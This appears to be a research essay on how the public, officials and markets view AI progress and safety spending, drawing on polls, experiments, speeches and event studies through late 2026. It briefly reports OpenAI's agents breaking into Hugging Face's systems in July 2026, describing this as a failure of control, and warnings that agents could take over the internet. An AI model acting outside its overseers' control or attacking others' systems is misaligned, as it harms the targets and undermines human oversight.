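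The same arithmetic is much more informative about how many people might think AI is both overfunded and disappointing. Only 8 per cent told Quinnipiac that AI was moving more slowly than they expected. Even if all of them also thought companies were investing too much, at least 46 per cent of the public would still see too much investment without finding progress slower than expected. A three-point error in both figures could lower this to 40 per cent. Most people who think the investment is excessive have not concluded that the technology is falling short, though some of them may never have expected much from it.

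To measure the overlap properly, a pollster has to ask the same people both questions and keep each person's answers together. In *Understanding support for AI regulation*, Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli (2025) used data of this kind from a German government telephone survey of 1,506 people, conducted on 26–28 June 2023. They fitted a Bayesian network, a statistical model that maps which answers depend on which others, to estimate how likely someone was to support legal requirements for AI given that person's politics, fears and view of the European Union's planned rules. Support depended strongly on whether people thought those rules were adequate.

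The German survey covered jobs, health care, misinformation and loss of control, but not investment or a bubble. A single American poll that included both YouGov's and Quinnipiac's questions would give an estimate in place of the range of 5 to 51 per cent.

### Public forecasts and expert forecasts

Quinnipiac's question about pace is also a rough check on the public's past forecasts. By their own account, 51 per cent of Americans had expected too little progress and 8 per cent too much. People often misremember their past expectations, particularly after months of dramatic news, but faulty memory alone is hard to accept as the explanation for such a lopsided result.

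*When Will AI Transform Society?* (2025), a survey of the Swedish public, found that respondents generally thought transformative developments in AI unlikely. Their expectations matched neither predictions of catastrophe nor predictions of rapid benefits. Estimates varied widely, and neither education nor gender correlated significantly with when people thought such developments would come. The paper raises the concern that governments may underinvest in long-term safety if the public considers transformative AI improbable. It also cautions that nobody knows how informed these guesses are.

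The expert forecasts that Naam examined were too high, while Greenblatt's was too low. The public seems to err more consistently by expecting too little, but this doesn't establish that experts forecast better, because the groups answered different kinds of questions. The Swedish respondents estimated when broad social changes would happen, Quinnipiac's respondents gave a general impression of how fast AI had advanced, and the experts predicted specific measurements.

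A fair comparison needs the same question for both groups, with a measurable outcome and a date, so that anyone can later check who came closer. The Forecasting Research Institute asks its panel of AI experts questions like this. Verasight's question about the boom had a date but didn't define "crash", so two people could look at share prices in November 2026 and disagree about who had been right.

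### Experiments that change what people are told

Polls can show that people who fear AI also favour regulating it, but they can't show that the fear produces the support. Someone might fear AI and favour regulating it because they distrust large companies. In a survey experiment, researchers randomly assign people to read different information and then ask everyone the same questions. Because the assignment is random, a large enough difference between the groups' answers must come from the information.

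*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested a common complaint that talk of human extinction draws attention away from problems AI already causes, such as bias and misinformation. In three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total, people read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic danger, described its present harms or emphasised its benefits. The catastrophic headlines increased concern about catastrophe but didn't reduce concern about present harms. Participants also worried more about the present harms than about catastrophe.

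Fabrizio Gilardi concluded that public debate "shouldn't be 'either-or'", in remarks published by the University of Zurich. A LessWrong forum post, *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, goes further, arguing that people should generally assume claims of distraction are false. That may be right about worry, since people can always worry more, but it is less clearly right about money, because a foundation or ministry can't spend the same money on two problems. Reading a few headlines in a survey is also a much weaker influence than months of news coverage, and the experiments' main results concern how worried people are, not which policies they would support or pay for.

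Messages that raise concern may still fail to make people act. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigns about the risk of extinction have not produced lasting public mobilisation. Drawing on message tests and earlier research, they argue that concern rises when campaigners talk about nearer harms, such as lost jobs, damaged relationships and poor mental health. This fits with Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, in which people worried more about present harms. Trippenbach, Scala and their colleagues work for advocacy, campaigning and policy organisations, so they have a professional interest in which messages succeed, but also a reason to want accurate tests.

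*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) reports a December 2025 conjoint experiment on policy preferences with 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Participants chose between pairs of invented proposals. Each proposal aimed at either innovation or safety, put either governments or companies in charge, and worked at either the national or international level. Because these features varied randomly and independently, the researchers could calculate how much each one affected people's choices.

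Proposals aimed at safety won about 56 per cent of the time, 12 percentage points more often than proposals aimed at innovation. This gap was about four times as large as the gap between government and company control, or between international and national rules. The preference for safety held for AI in workplaces, policing and warfare. It was strongest in Britain, Germany and the United States, modest in India, and too small in China to be statistically significant.

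People who saw AI as risky, unpredictable or likely to affect them personally preferred safety more strongly than others did. This is the closest the study comes to linking beliefs about AI progress with support for safety policy, but it is only a correlation, because Lundgren and Tallberg randomised the proposals and could not randomise people's existing beliefs about AI. People who find AI unpredictable may differ from others in many ways that also affect their politics.

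A more direct test would vary when people think advanced AI will arrive. Researchers could tell randomly chosen groups that experts expect it in 2028, 2035 or 2060, then ask how much the government should spend on AI safety. Another group could read that AI companies' share prices had halved while AI models' test scores kept rising. If support for spending dropped in that group, people would be treating a market fall as news about the technology.

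The experiments described here did neither. Hoes and Gilardi varied the kind of danger, Trippenbach and colleagues compared messages about different harms, and Lundgren and Tallberg varied the design of regulation. An early date might make safety work feel urgent or persuade people that it is too late to do much.

### Support for safety rules and for safety spending

Americans overwhelmingly support safety rules for AI. The Quinnipiac University Poll's September survey, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), found that 86 per cent favoured requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development, while 9 per cent were opposed. When respondents were asked to choose what American AI companies should do, 30 per cent wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and another 47 per cent wanted them to slow down.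 CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), also from September, likewise found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

Quinnipiac released its poll after widely reported warnings about AI agents acting outside human control, and 73 per cent of respondents were concerned that future systems could threaten human survival. Public support for slowing down advanced AI predated that news. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) found such support in an American survey from 2023. In Annenberg's first wave, several months before the September warnings, 65 per cent thought the government had done too little to regulate AI.

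None of these results measures support for spending money on safety. Quinnipiac's question did mention a drawback, slower AI development, which makes the 86 per cent more convincing than if it had mentioned none. But many respondents would have seen slower development as a benefit, given that 63 per cent of Americans had told Pew that AI was advancing too quickly. A question about funding would have to name an amount and say whether it would come from higher taxes, other programmes or the companies. Support could be much lower if people had to give something up.

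Gottfried and colleagues found that 67 per cent of Americans had little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI effectively, up from 62 per cent in 2024. CBS News (2026) polled 2,064 adults on 13–15 May and found that two-thirds doubted government policy would make sure people used AI appropriately. Voters with these doubts may want strict rules but still object to giving a public testing institute more money, because they expect the government to waste it. Others may see the government's failures as a reason to increase the funding.

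Officials might also be less keen on safety than their voters. Lundgren and Tallberg found that highly educated people with high incomes and professional or managerial jobs had a weaker preference for safety over innovation than everyone else. Most legislators come from that group.

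## What legislators and officials believe: surveys, speeches and bills

Pollsters survey officials far less often than they survey the public, and they rarely ask officials how fast AI will advance. Most surveys of officials cover risks, rules or how well informed they feel. Speeches and bills provide some of the missing evidence, but politicians write them for an audience.

### Surveys of officials

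*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports two surveys of elected officials from American counties, municipalities and townships, conducted in spring 2022 and spring 2023, before and after ChatGPT's launch. The first received 524 complete responses and the second 504. CivicPulse, a non-profit that polls officials, drew a separate random sample each time, so the surveys can show changes across the group but not in individual officials. Respondents came from somewhat larger and better-educated places than average. In 2022, the median county in the sample had about 42,000 people, compared with about 26,000 for all counties.

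The share of local officials who agreed that the government should regulate AI rose from 56 to 74 per cent. It rose from 43 to 68 per cent among Republicans and from 75 to 84 per cent among Democrats. Officials' expectations of AI's effects between 2025 and 2050 changed less, with no statistically significant shift on any individual question. However, an index of expected benefits did fall significantly when the researchers estimated the missing opinions of those who answered "don't know" instead of counting them as neutral. On a broader question about AI's effect on the country up to 2100, the share who expected harm rose from 35 to 55 per cent. Officials clearly became more supportive of regulation and probably became more pessimistic about AI, but the researchers did not ask whether they thought AI was advancing faster.

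Before answering the same survey's question about 2100, some officials, chosen at random, read a reminder that children born in their community today might live to see that year. Their answers were 0.12 points more positive than the other officials' on a scale from −2 to +2, a difference that could easily be chance. Just over half of all respondents said they would feel inadequately informed if they had to make decisions about AI, and 57 per cent thought their local government was unlikely to face such decisions in the next few years.

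British members of parliament (MPs) reported even less confidence in June 2023. Appraise's *MP survey 2023* (2023) found that 44 per cent felt optimistic about AI, but only 23 per cent felt they understood what it meant for citizens and society. YouGov questioned just over 100 MPs for the survey, according to the technology news site DIGIT, so each percentage could be off by about nine points.

A survey of congressional aides, who do much of the drafting of American laws, covered only who should regulate AI. The Institute for Family Studies' *New Survey Reveals Majority of Congressional Aides Favor Federal-State Hybrid* (2026) reports that 57 per cent wanted a combination of federal and state rules. HillFaith's *HILL STAFF VIEWS* puts support for federal rules alone, the White House's preference, at 37 per cent. These answers don't show whether aides believe that AI is about to transform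 the world or that it has stalled.

The most direct evidence on expected progress comes from a survey by the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports the responses of 111 national security specialists, about 32 per cent of the 350 invited to take part between April and July 2026. Most had worked for the American government or still did. Their median forecast for AI with human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains was 2032, and 80 per cent expected it by 2035. The median forecast for AI that significantly surpasses humans was 2038, although 20 respondents said it would never follow.

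They disagreed much more about danger. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years was 33 per cent, but the middle half of the estimates ran from 15 to 75 per cent. The survey closed on 15 July, just before the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face became public, so the estimates do not reflect that news.

The 2032 forecast is not a reliable guide to what the typical official expects. The researchers recruited through professional networks and referrals, and 93 per cent of participants had already worked on AI policy, risk or strategy. The survey also had support from the Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned for a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. In written answers, respondents agreed almost unanimously that their colleagues in the national security community underestimate the pace of AI progress.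 One complained, "We are fighting the war of 2023 still."

But a vocal minority accused companies of bending the definition of general AI to attract investment. One respondent thought people greatly overestimated the returns from current AI and greatly underestimated its risks.

### Four positions on AI

Politicians differ in whether they describe AI companies as overpriced and whether they describe AI systems as a grave threat. Combining these two differences gives four positions, each of which would lead to different policies.

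| Position | What the speaker believes | What the speaker would probably support |
|---|---|---|
| **Overvalued and harmless** | AI companies cost too much, and their systems can't do grave harm | Protection for savers and taxpayers, little safety spending |
| **Overvalued and dangerous** | AI companies cost too much, and their systems could do grave harm | Financial protection and strict safety rules |
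| **Real and manageable** | AI is advancing, and existing institutions can handle the risks | Faster adoption, some testing |
| **Real and dangerous** | AI is advancing beyond what existing institutions can handle | Pauses, bans or much more safety work |

"Overvalued" and "real" are not opposites. The labels describe what a politician emphasises, and one politician can fit more than one of them.

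Maxine Waters, the senior Democrat on the House Financial Services Committee, emphasises asset prices. On 29 October 2026, she and Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, introduced a resolution against bailing out companies or executives if an AI bubble collapses. Eleven other Democrats joined them, according to the House Financial Services Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Maxine Waters and Congressional Progressive Caucus Chair Greg Casar Lead* (2026). The resolution cites trillions of dollars of debt at AI-related firms, much of it from lightly supervised private lenders, and American share prices that are almost as high relative to profits as at the peak of the 1990s technology bubble. Its sponsors want any federal help to go to workers, retirees and poor communities.

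Waters compared the danger to the 2008 financial crisis. A crash would be a danger even if AI systems were perfectly safe. Casar has backed measures on both financial risk and the risks of AI itself. He and Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill on superintelligence on 3 September, eight weeks before the bailout resolution. It is consistent to fear both that investors have paid too much for AI companies and that those companies may build something too powerful.

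Brad Sherman, a California Democrat, may be another case like Casar's. He also sponsored the bailout resolution, and *What Washington Says About AGI*, a review of politicians' public statements, lists him among the members of Congress who take both general AI and its risks seriously.

Central-bank warnings, such as those from the BIS about share prices and debt, also focus on financial risks. None of these officials has claimed that AI is both overpriced and harmless. Some don't mention harm from AI systems, but that may be because it is outside a financial regulator's job.

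The White House has mostly treated AI as real and manageable. At Davos in January 2026, David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, said he feared a "fit of pessimism" that would lead to too much regulation. He cited a survey in which 83 per cent of people in China saw AI as more beneficial than harmful, against 39 per cent in the United States (Bove, 2026, *America could 'lose the AI race' because of too much 'pessimism'*). Sacks evidently believed that public opinion could change AI policy, and he wanted to prevent that from happening. The Pentagon acknowledged a danger in its AI strategy from the same month, but concluded that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (quoted by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues).

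By October, the administration was paying more attention to that danger. Its new Super Intelligence Force commissioned a report at its first meeting on AI risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models, according to Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*. It also asked for an incident-reporting system. Officials could take these steps and still believe that AI is manageable, but the steps go beyond treating pessimism as the main problem.

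British ministers hold a more cautious version of the same position. In December 2025, Baroness Lloyd of Effra told the House of Lords that the future of general AI and superintelligence was uncertain but that the government must take the possibility seriously. A month later, the technology minister Kanishka Narayan said the government was optimistic about AI but that advanced systems could bring serious security risks.

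Other politicians think the danger justifies a halt. Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic Senate candidate in Michigan, called in October for a ban on superintelligence and on AI that improves itself. After the midterm elections, Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona demanded an immediate pause in advanced AI development, according to International Business Times UK's *Tech Stocks Just Crashed by $2.3 Trillion* (2026).

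*What Washington Says About AGI* suggests that such views were rare in Congress in early 2026. It used one AI model to search for every member's public statements and another to score them. The search found no substantial quotations about AI from 151 members, more than a quarter of Congress. Only about 20 members, split evenly between the parties, seemed to take artificial general intelligence seriously. At least seven of them, six of whom were Republicans, worried mainly about losing a race with China. A politician can therefore expect very powerful AI and conclude that the country should build it faster.

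The author calls the scores noisy, and they predate the summer's AI incidents. But even if the true number were twice as high, most members would still not have publicly treated human-level AI as a serious prospect.

### Ursula von der Leyen's claim about human reasoning

European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen discussed AI forecasts in a speech about the European Union's budget on 20 May 2025. When the EU negotiated its current budget, she said, officials had expected AI to approach human reasoning only around 2050, but "now we expect this to happen already next year." The longer passage in the Lifeboat Foundation's *President of European Commission expects human-level AI by 2026* shows that she was arguing for a flexible budget that could respond quickly, since nobody could tell where innovation would lead.

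Von der Leyen had been more careful in Paris a few months earlier, when she said that "some expect" models to approach human reasoning within a year (*Speech by President von der Leyen at the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit*). By May, she was presenting the forecast as what "we" expected.

The Irish Council for Civil Liberties asked the Commission for the documents behind the claim. According to L'Indipendente's *La Commissione Europea si allinea ufficialmente alla voce delle Big Tech* (2025), the Commission replied after about three months that it had relied on its staff's professional knowledge, scientific literature and four named experts. Three of the experts ran companies that profit from AI: Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Sam Altman of OpenAI. The fourth was Yoshua Bengio, a professor at the University of Montreal who won the Turing Award, computing's highest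 honour.

On 10 November, 73 scientists asked von der Leyen to withdraw the statement (MLex, *European Commission asked by 73 scientists to withdraw 'AI hype' statement*, 2025). In their letter, reproduced in the Czech blog post *AI a velká očekávání (4)* (2025), they called the three executives' claims marketing driven by profit and ideology. They wanted her to check companies' claims carefully and seek impartial evidence (RTÉ, *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment*), and warned that she was close to enabling a speculative bubble (The National, 2025). A week later, the letter had more than 200 signatures.

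The scientists were right that the executives had an interest in the forecast. A government that expects human-level AI next year is more likely to buy chips and AI services, and less likely to risk falling behind by regulating. But the letter lists only the three executives as her sources and omits Bengio, so the charge that she relied on marketing doesn't account for all of her sources. The scientists also complained that the executives' statements lacked "formal proof", but no forecast of technical progress can be formally proved.

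The May 2025 claim was hype, judged on the evidence available then rather than on what happened in 2026. METR's time-horizon measurements already showed fast improvement, so von der Leyen had good reason to expect rapid progress, but much less reason to give a date for human reasoning in general. The Commission's reply doesn't explain why she dropped the caution of the Paris speech. "Approach human reasoning" is also so vague that later test results could not prove either side wrong.

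The forecast may have influenced policy too. Shrishak and Birhane (2025) argue in *AI hype is steering EU policy off course* that similar speculation shaped the Commission's AI Continent plan, which expects the next generation of models to bring a leap in capabilities. The plan mainly aims to build up Europe's AI industry. If belief in rapid progress did influence European spending, at least some of the money probably went to making AI more capable, with no guarantee of extra money for safety.

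In a second European case, Ekaterina Zaharieva, the EU's research commissioner, said in September 2025 that AI could raise patent filings in materials science by almost 40 per cent. Her source appears to have been a paper by a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, according to Science|Business (2025). A Commission spokesperson did not deny this. The paper had been withdrawn in May after the university investigated doubts about whether it was genuine. Officials can thus repeat exaggerated claims from universities as well as from companies.

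### What shapes officials' beliefs

A legislator's committee largely determines which parts of AI they hear about. Waters's committee oversees banks and markets, so it naturally focuses on debt and bailouts. The Senate Armed Services Committee approved language in July 2026 that would bar AI from decisions to launch nuclear weapons. In Britain, the Joint Committee on Human Rights questioned Ethan Mollick, who studies how people use AI at work, and Roman Yampolskiy, who argues that people will be unable to control superintelligence. Members of these committees could all call AI a serious risk but have very different risks in mind.

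Members at the same meeting can also have different worries about AI. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Office of Rep. Dave Min, 2026) describes a House subcommittee's roundtable in April 2026. One member worried about federal workers giving sensitive data to chatbots, and another about AI-made pornography that uses a real person's likeness. A third feared that an AI system might refuse on moral grounds to let the American military use lethal force. Safety researchers usually worry about AI disobeying people too, but few would choose that example.

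Companies have an advantage in explaining AI to officials because they understand their systems best and many officials can't check what they are told. Several specialists surveyed by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues said that a lack of technical staff made the government dependent on industry, and one described policymakers as "poorly equipped to separate promotional hype from technical reality". Others pointed out that the government has little capacity to test systems independently. Without its own tests, a government may believe exaggerated claims or dismiss a true warning as hype.

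Independent expertise helps, and governments can seek it out. The European Commission's AI Office convened a forum of experts to assess where frontier AI was heading, though it also asked them how Europe could build such systems itself. In Congress, three of the members most concerned about AI safety have technical training or are acquiring it, according to *What Washington Says About AGI*. Bill Foster used neural networks in particle physics in the 1990s, Ted Lieu has a computer science degree, and Don Beyer is studying machine learning. Three people are too few to show that technical knowledge causes concern, and someone already worried about AI may be more inclined to study it.

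In a survey of 2,060 federal policymakers and senior staff by the consultancy Penta Group, 27 per cent said AI informed their view of a topic, up from 17 per cent in 2025. Axios' *AI use surges among policymakers* (2026) reports that this put AI level with experts and web searches. Officials who use AI this way have at least some direct experience of what released products can do, but that tells them little about unreleased models.

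ControlAI, a non-profit that briefs legislators and warns of human extinction from superintelligence, has persuaded more than 100 British lawmakers to back its call for regulation. But its founder, Andrea Miotti, said most lawmakers had still not heard of superintelligence, according to The Epoch Times' *More than 100 UK lawmakers back call for regulations on advanced AI*. Some supporters have also sponsored legislation. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* describes an amendment, co-sponsored by 11 MPs from three parties, that would require ministers to report on the causes of AI emergencies, including superintelligence.

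### Campaign money

Money affects who gets elected and what candidates think it is safe to say. Leading the Future is a super PAC, an American political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates. It launched in 2025 with more than $100 million from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, the investor Ron Conway and OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman. Hashim, who edits the newsletter Transformer, says it aims to discourage politicians from regulating AI.

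By mid-October 2026, the committee had spent only $28.4 million, and it and its affiliates had a little over $20 million left. It had reported no new donations for the third quarter. Brockman had withdrawn a $25 million donation after protests from OpenAI staff, and an aide to Conway said Conway regretted giving. Hashim acknowledges that Transformer's reporting may have helped cause the staff protests, so he is not a neutral source on the committee's troubles.

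Its most expensive campaign shows how little money can achieve when opinion is moving the other way. Leading the Future spent $8.2 million against Alex Bores, a New York state legislator and supporter of AI safety laws who was running for Congress. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, but Lasher later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies.

Committees that favour safety rules were becoming stronger. Public First, which Anthropic backs, gave another $3 million to a group supporting Scott Wiener, a longtime advocate of AI safety in California. Tomorrow Together announced $4 million in spending, and Guardrails Alliance had spent $1.2 million against candidates backed by Leading the Future. Hashim and Irwin report that employees of OpenAI and Anthropic provided some of the money for safety campaigns. Wealth from AI was therefore funding both sides, and a crash could reduce the campaign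 funds of both.

It is hard to tell how much any of this changed what politicians believe. Candidates may adopt a position to attract money, or donors may find candidates who already hold it. In its last reported month before mid-October, Leading the Future spent $200,000 to support Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican who had co-sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act. He was an odd choice if the committee was trying to buy opposition to AI regulation.

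### Why speeches are weak evidence of belief

Speeches often contain other people's words. An MP who opened a debate on AI safety in the UK Parliament thanked two members of the campaign group PauseAI, among others, for help preparing. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced a bill, drawn up by ControlAI, to prevent the development of superintelligence. Both MPs may have been sincere, but a reader can't tell from their words how much of the argument they would have made unprompted.

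Speakers also adapt claims to their purpose. Von der Leyen wanted a flexible budget, and a startling forecast helped her case. El-Sayed and the sponsors of the bailout resolution spoke shortly before an election in which voters were anxious about AI. ArcaMax reported that, with few working days left in Congress before that election, the arguments behind AI bills could matter more than the bills themselves.

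Introducing a bill usually takes more commitment than giving a speech, but it can still require very little of a politician. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* points out that bills like Sobel's, which individual MPs introduce without government backing, very rarely become law. Their sponsors seldom have to defend the bills' costs or choose what to cut to pay for them.

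A legislator's statements and bills can also suggest different concerns. *What Washington Says About AGI* classed Senator Elissa Slotkin as concerned mainly about China and not about safety. In March 2026, she introduced a bill to restrict the Pentagon's use of AI for lethal force, surveillance of Americans and nuclear weapons. She may have changed her mind, or the model that scored her may have used a narrower definition of safety.

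A commenter on that review, who had recently started working in politics, advised readers to compare what members say with how they vote. Votes are also ambiguous, because every bill has flaws that a worried politician can use as an excuse to oppose it. The best evidence comes from choices that require a sacrifice, such as voting against one's party, turning down a donor or moving money from a popular programme to AI testing. Beyer started a master's degree in machine learning in his seventies, which is a better sign that he takes the technology seriously than any speech, though it doesn't show how much public money he would spend on making it safe.

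## How political opinion moved after model releases and market falls

Politicians' statements reveal more about their beliefs when made soon after news that could have changed their minds. Five episodes between January 2025 and December 2026 brought such news: a cheap Chinese model, a disappointing American one, a warning from the heads of AI companies, an election and the largest share listing on record.

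### How an event study works

An event study compares conditions just before a dated event with conditions just after it. For share prices, the researcher first estimates how a share would have moved without the event, usually from how it has followed the whole market in the past. Subtracting that estimate from the actual move gives the "abnormal return":

abnormal return = R − (a + bM)

R is the share's return on the day and M is the market's. The constants a and b come from fitting a line to earlier, quieter days. Suppose a chip maker's shares usually move 1.5 per cent for every 1 per cent move in the market, so b is 1.5, and suppose a is close to zero. If the market falls 2 per cent and the shares fall 7 per cent, the researcher would expect a 3 per cent fall and attributes the other 4 points to the event. Finally, the researcher checks how often a gap that large occurs on ordinary days,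 as Andrews and Farboodi did with random dates in their study of bond yields.

This method is awkward to use on AI shares because AI companies make up so much of the American stock market. If falls in Nvidia and Microsoft lower a whole index, subtracting the index's fall removes part of the effect the researcher is trying to measure. Companies with little connection to AI, such as those in health care, make a better comparison.

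For public opinion, the main practical problem is sample size. With two separate random samples of 1,000 people and opinion split about evenly, the margin of error on the change is

1.96 × √(0.25/1000 + 0.25/1000) ≈ 4.4 percentage points

To reduce that margin to 2 points, the pollster would need about 4,800 people in each sample. It would need far fewer if it interviewed the same people twice, as Annenberg did.

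The main weakness of any event study is that other things happen at the same time as the event. Measuring over a short window reduces this problem, and it suits share prices, which respond within minutes. But polls take days or weeks, and legislators need months to write a bill. A window long enough to catch a change in the law will also include elections, wars, interest-rate decisions and several more AI model releases.

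The five episodes here all made headlines, so they may exaggerate the effect of a typical model release. Andrews and Farboodi studied 30 releases and found no clear pattern in Nvidia's shares or the S&P 500. Pollsters did not plan surveys around these dates, so most of the evidence on opinion is what politicians said and did.

### DeepSeek, January 2025

The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025. R1 roughly matched o1, OpenAI's leading reasoning model at the time, on tests of mathematics and programming, and anyone could download it. DeepSeek said the final training run for the model R1 was built on cost about $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and experiments. Both R1's performance and the low training cost were technical advances.

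On 27 January, Nvidia's shares fell 17 per cent. The company lost almost $600 billion in value, the largest one-day loss by any company up to then, and the Nasdaq Composite fell about 3 per cent. Investors feared that developers who copied DeepSeek's methods would need fewer chips. Shares in Apple and Meta, which stood to gain from cheaper AI, rose the same day, suggesting that investors had not lost faith in the technology itself.

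Even the date of this event is debatable. DeepSeek had published the cost figure a month before share prices fell, and had released R1 a week before. Many investors seem to have noticed only when DeepSeek's app reached the top of Apple's American download chart. A study with a three-day window around the release would have missed the fall. If it had looked at American policy instead, it would have found a large but unrelated change, because Donald Trump took office on 20 January and immediately revoked President Biden's executive order on AI safety.

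Trump called DeepSeek's success a "wake-up call" for American industry and welcomed the prospect of cheaper AI. Within days, Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill to cut AI ties with China, and Texas banned DeepSeek from state government devices. Members of the House then proposed a similar ban for federal devices. DeepSeek very probably prompted these measures, since they came so quickly and had such an obvious target. They dealt with Chinese competition and data security, and didn't fund AI safety research.

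### GPT-5 and David Sacks's argument, August 2025

OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 after months of high expectations. Many users found it only slightly better than earlier models, and some disliked the change so much that OpenAI brought an older model back within days. But METR estimated that GPT-5 had a 50% chance of completing software tasks that take human experts about 2 hours 17 minutes, compared with about an hour and a half for o3, which OpenAI had released in April. The estimate was imprecise but close to the existing trend.

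David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, drew a larger conclusion from the state of the industry that month. Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* reproduces his argument in full. People who predicted a "rapid take-off", he wrote, expected the leading AI model to use its intelligence to improve itself, leave its rivals behind and soon become superintelligent. If they were right, the gap between the best model and the others should have been widening. Sacks saw the opposite:

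- the leading models had similar benchmark scores;
- companies kept overtaking one another with each new release;
- models were developing different strengths, such as programming or mathematics, and none was becoming best at everything.

Sacks concluded that the predictions of doom had been wrong. He also thought it was good that five American companies had similar models, because they would check one another's power. In his view, the worst likely outcome was an alliance of corporate and state power, which a single dominant company would make easier. He also considered forecasts of mass unemployment exaggerated because, he said, models still couldn't set their own goals and needed people to prompt them and check their work.

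Sacks praised strong improvements in quality and price and did not claim that AI had stalled. He acknowledged that the fast-moving race could change. The economics blogger, though pleased with GPT-5, agreed with him and found the replies to Sacks's post unconvincing.

The closeness of rival models in August 2025, which Sacks cited, is strong evidence that no company had begun a runaway lead by then. But the people he was answering mostly feared a take-off that had yet to start. *AI 2027*, the best-known scenario of this kind, appeared four months before GPT-5 and puts the take-off in 2027. Sacks's evidence is weak against that claim, because companies can overtake one another before a take-off just as they would if none were coming.

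A calculation with invented numbers shows how little the clustering should change a forecast. Suppose an observer gives a future take-off a 20 per cent chance, and thinks today's models would be clustered with a probability of 70 per cent if it is coming and 90 per cent if it isn't. On seeing the clustering, the observer should lower the forecast to

(0.20 × 0.70) / (0.20 × 0.70 + 0.80 × 0.90) ≈ 16 per cent

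Clustering describes how close companies are to each other, not how fast they advance. Five companies could all advance very fast while staying level, and any of them could still lose control of a system. A balance of power offers little protection against such an accident.

Later models gave both sides some support. The best systems' time horizons had reached eight hours or more by May 2026. METR revised its task collection after GPT-5's launch, so these figures aren't strictly comparable with earlier ones, but they show no sign of a stall. METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic tentatively attributed most of the company's faster progress to AI's own help with research. Sacks's opponents had described this mechanism, though it was at an early stage and its size was very uncertain.

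But Sacks was still right about clustering: no company had pulled far ahead. The fund manager Dan Niles, quoted in Ya Libnan's *Anthropic was supposed to save the AI trade. What went wrong?* (2026), said that Anthropic and OpenAI were fighting a price war in November 2026. A company with a runaway lead would have little reason to cut its prices. Sacks was wrong, however, to treat the lack of a runaway leader as a refutation of people who expected one to emerge later.

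GPT-5 probably didn't change policy, or even Sacks's mind. Two weeks before the launch, the White House had published an AI Action Plan that favoured faster building and lighter regulation. Trump issued his order against state AI laws in December, but Congress had debated a ban on such laws before GPT-5 was released. Sacks could have found support for his existing position in almost any launch that wasn't a breakthrough.

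Share prices showed no sign of alarm either. The Nasdaq Composite closed at a record the day after the launch. It fell about 1.5 per cent on 19 August, but by then Sam Altman had said investors were overexcited about AI, and a report from researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had found that most companies' AI trials produced no measurable return. GPT-5's poor reception may also have contributed, but the timing doesn't distinguish its effect from those of the other two events.

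### The Hugging Face attack and the call to slow down, July to September 2026

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, which showed both considerable skill and a serious failure of control. By September, cyberattacks by AI agents had become a cause of opposition to the industry, as data centres already had, according to Reuters' *Global AI stocks fall as industry chiefs call for slowing development* (2026).

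More warnings soon followed. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and said that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. On 10 September, Anthropic reported that people had used its Claude models for weapons development, cyber operations, surveillance and fraud. Two days later, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to slow down. He warned that within six to twelve months, AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Altman and Elon Musk agreed with him. The Straits Times' *Global AI stocks tumble as industry’s biggest names sound the alarm* reported that Altman also ruled out listing OpenAI's shares in 2026, citing safety.

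Amodei published on a Saturday, so investors could not respond until Monday 14 September. Shares in SoftBank, the Japanese investor in OpenAI, fell by as much as 13.2 per cent during the day. An index of chip makers fell about 6 per cent in early New York trading, according to Reuters' *Nasdaq drags on Wall St as AI slowdown fears hammer Nvidia, chipmakers* (2026).

Nvidia closed down 3.3 per cent and AMD 4 per cent, according to The News International's *AI stocks plunge worldwide as industry leaders call for development slowdown* (2026). The wider market fell modestly. The same newspaper reported a 0.5 per cent fall in a fund that tracks the Nasdaq, and CBS News' *Tech stocks slump after AI execs call for industry slowdown* (2026) reported a 1 per cent fall in the Nasdaq itself.

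Amodei's essay best explains why some shares fell that day and others rose. Makers of chips, chip-making equipment and power equipment lost most, while ServiceNow, Adobe and Workday, software companies whose business AI threatens, rose between 3 and 4 per cent in early trading. A slower AI race would reduce orders for chips and give software companies more time to adapt. There were plenty of other reasons for shares to fall. Inflation had accelerated, Brent crude oil had risen about 4 per cent to almost $109 a barrel, and traders saw a nearly 89 per cent chance that the Federal Reserve would raise interest rates that week. But higher interest rates should have hurt the software companies as well.

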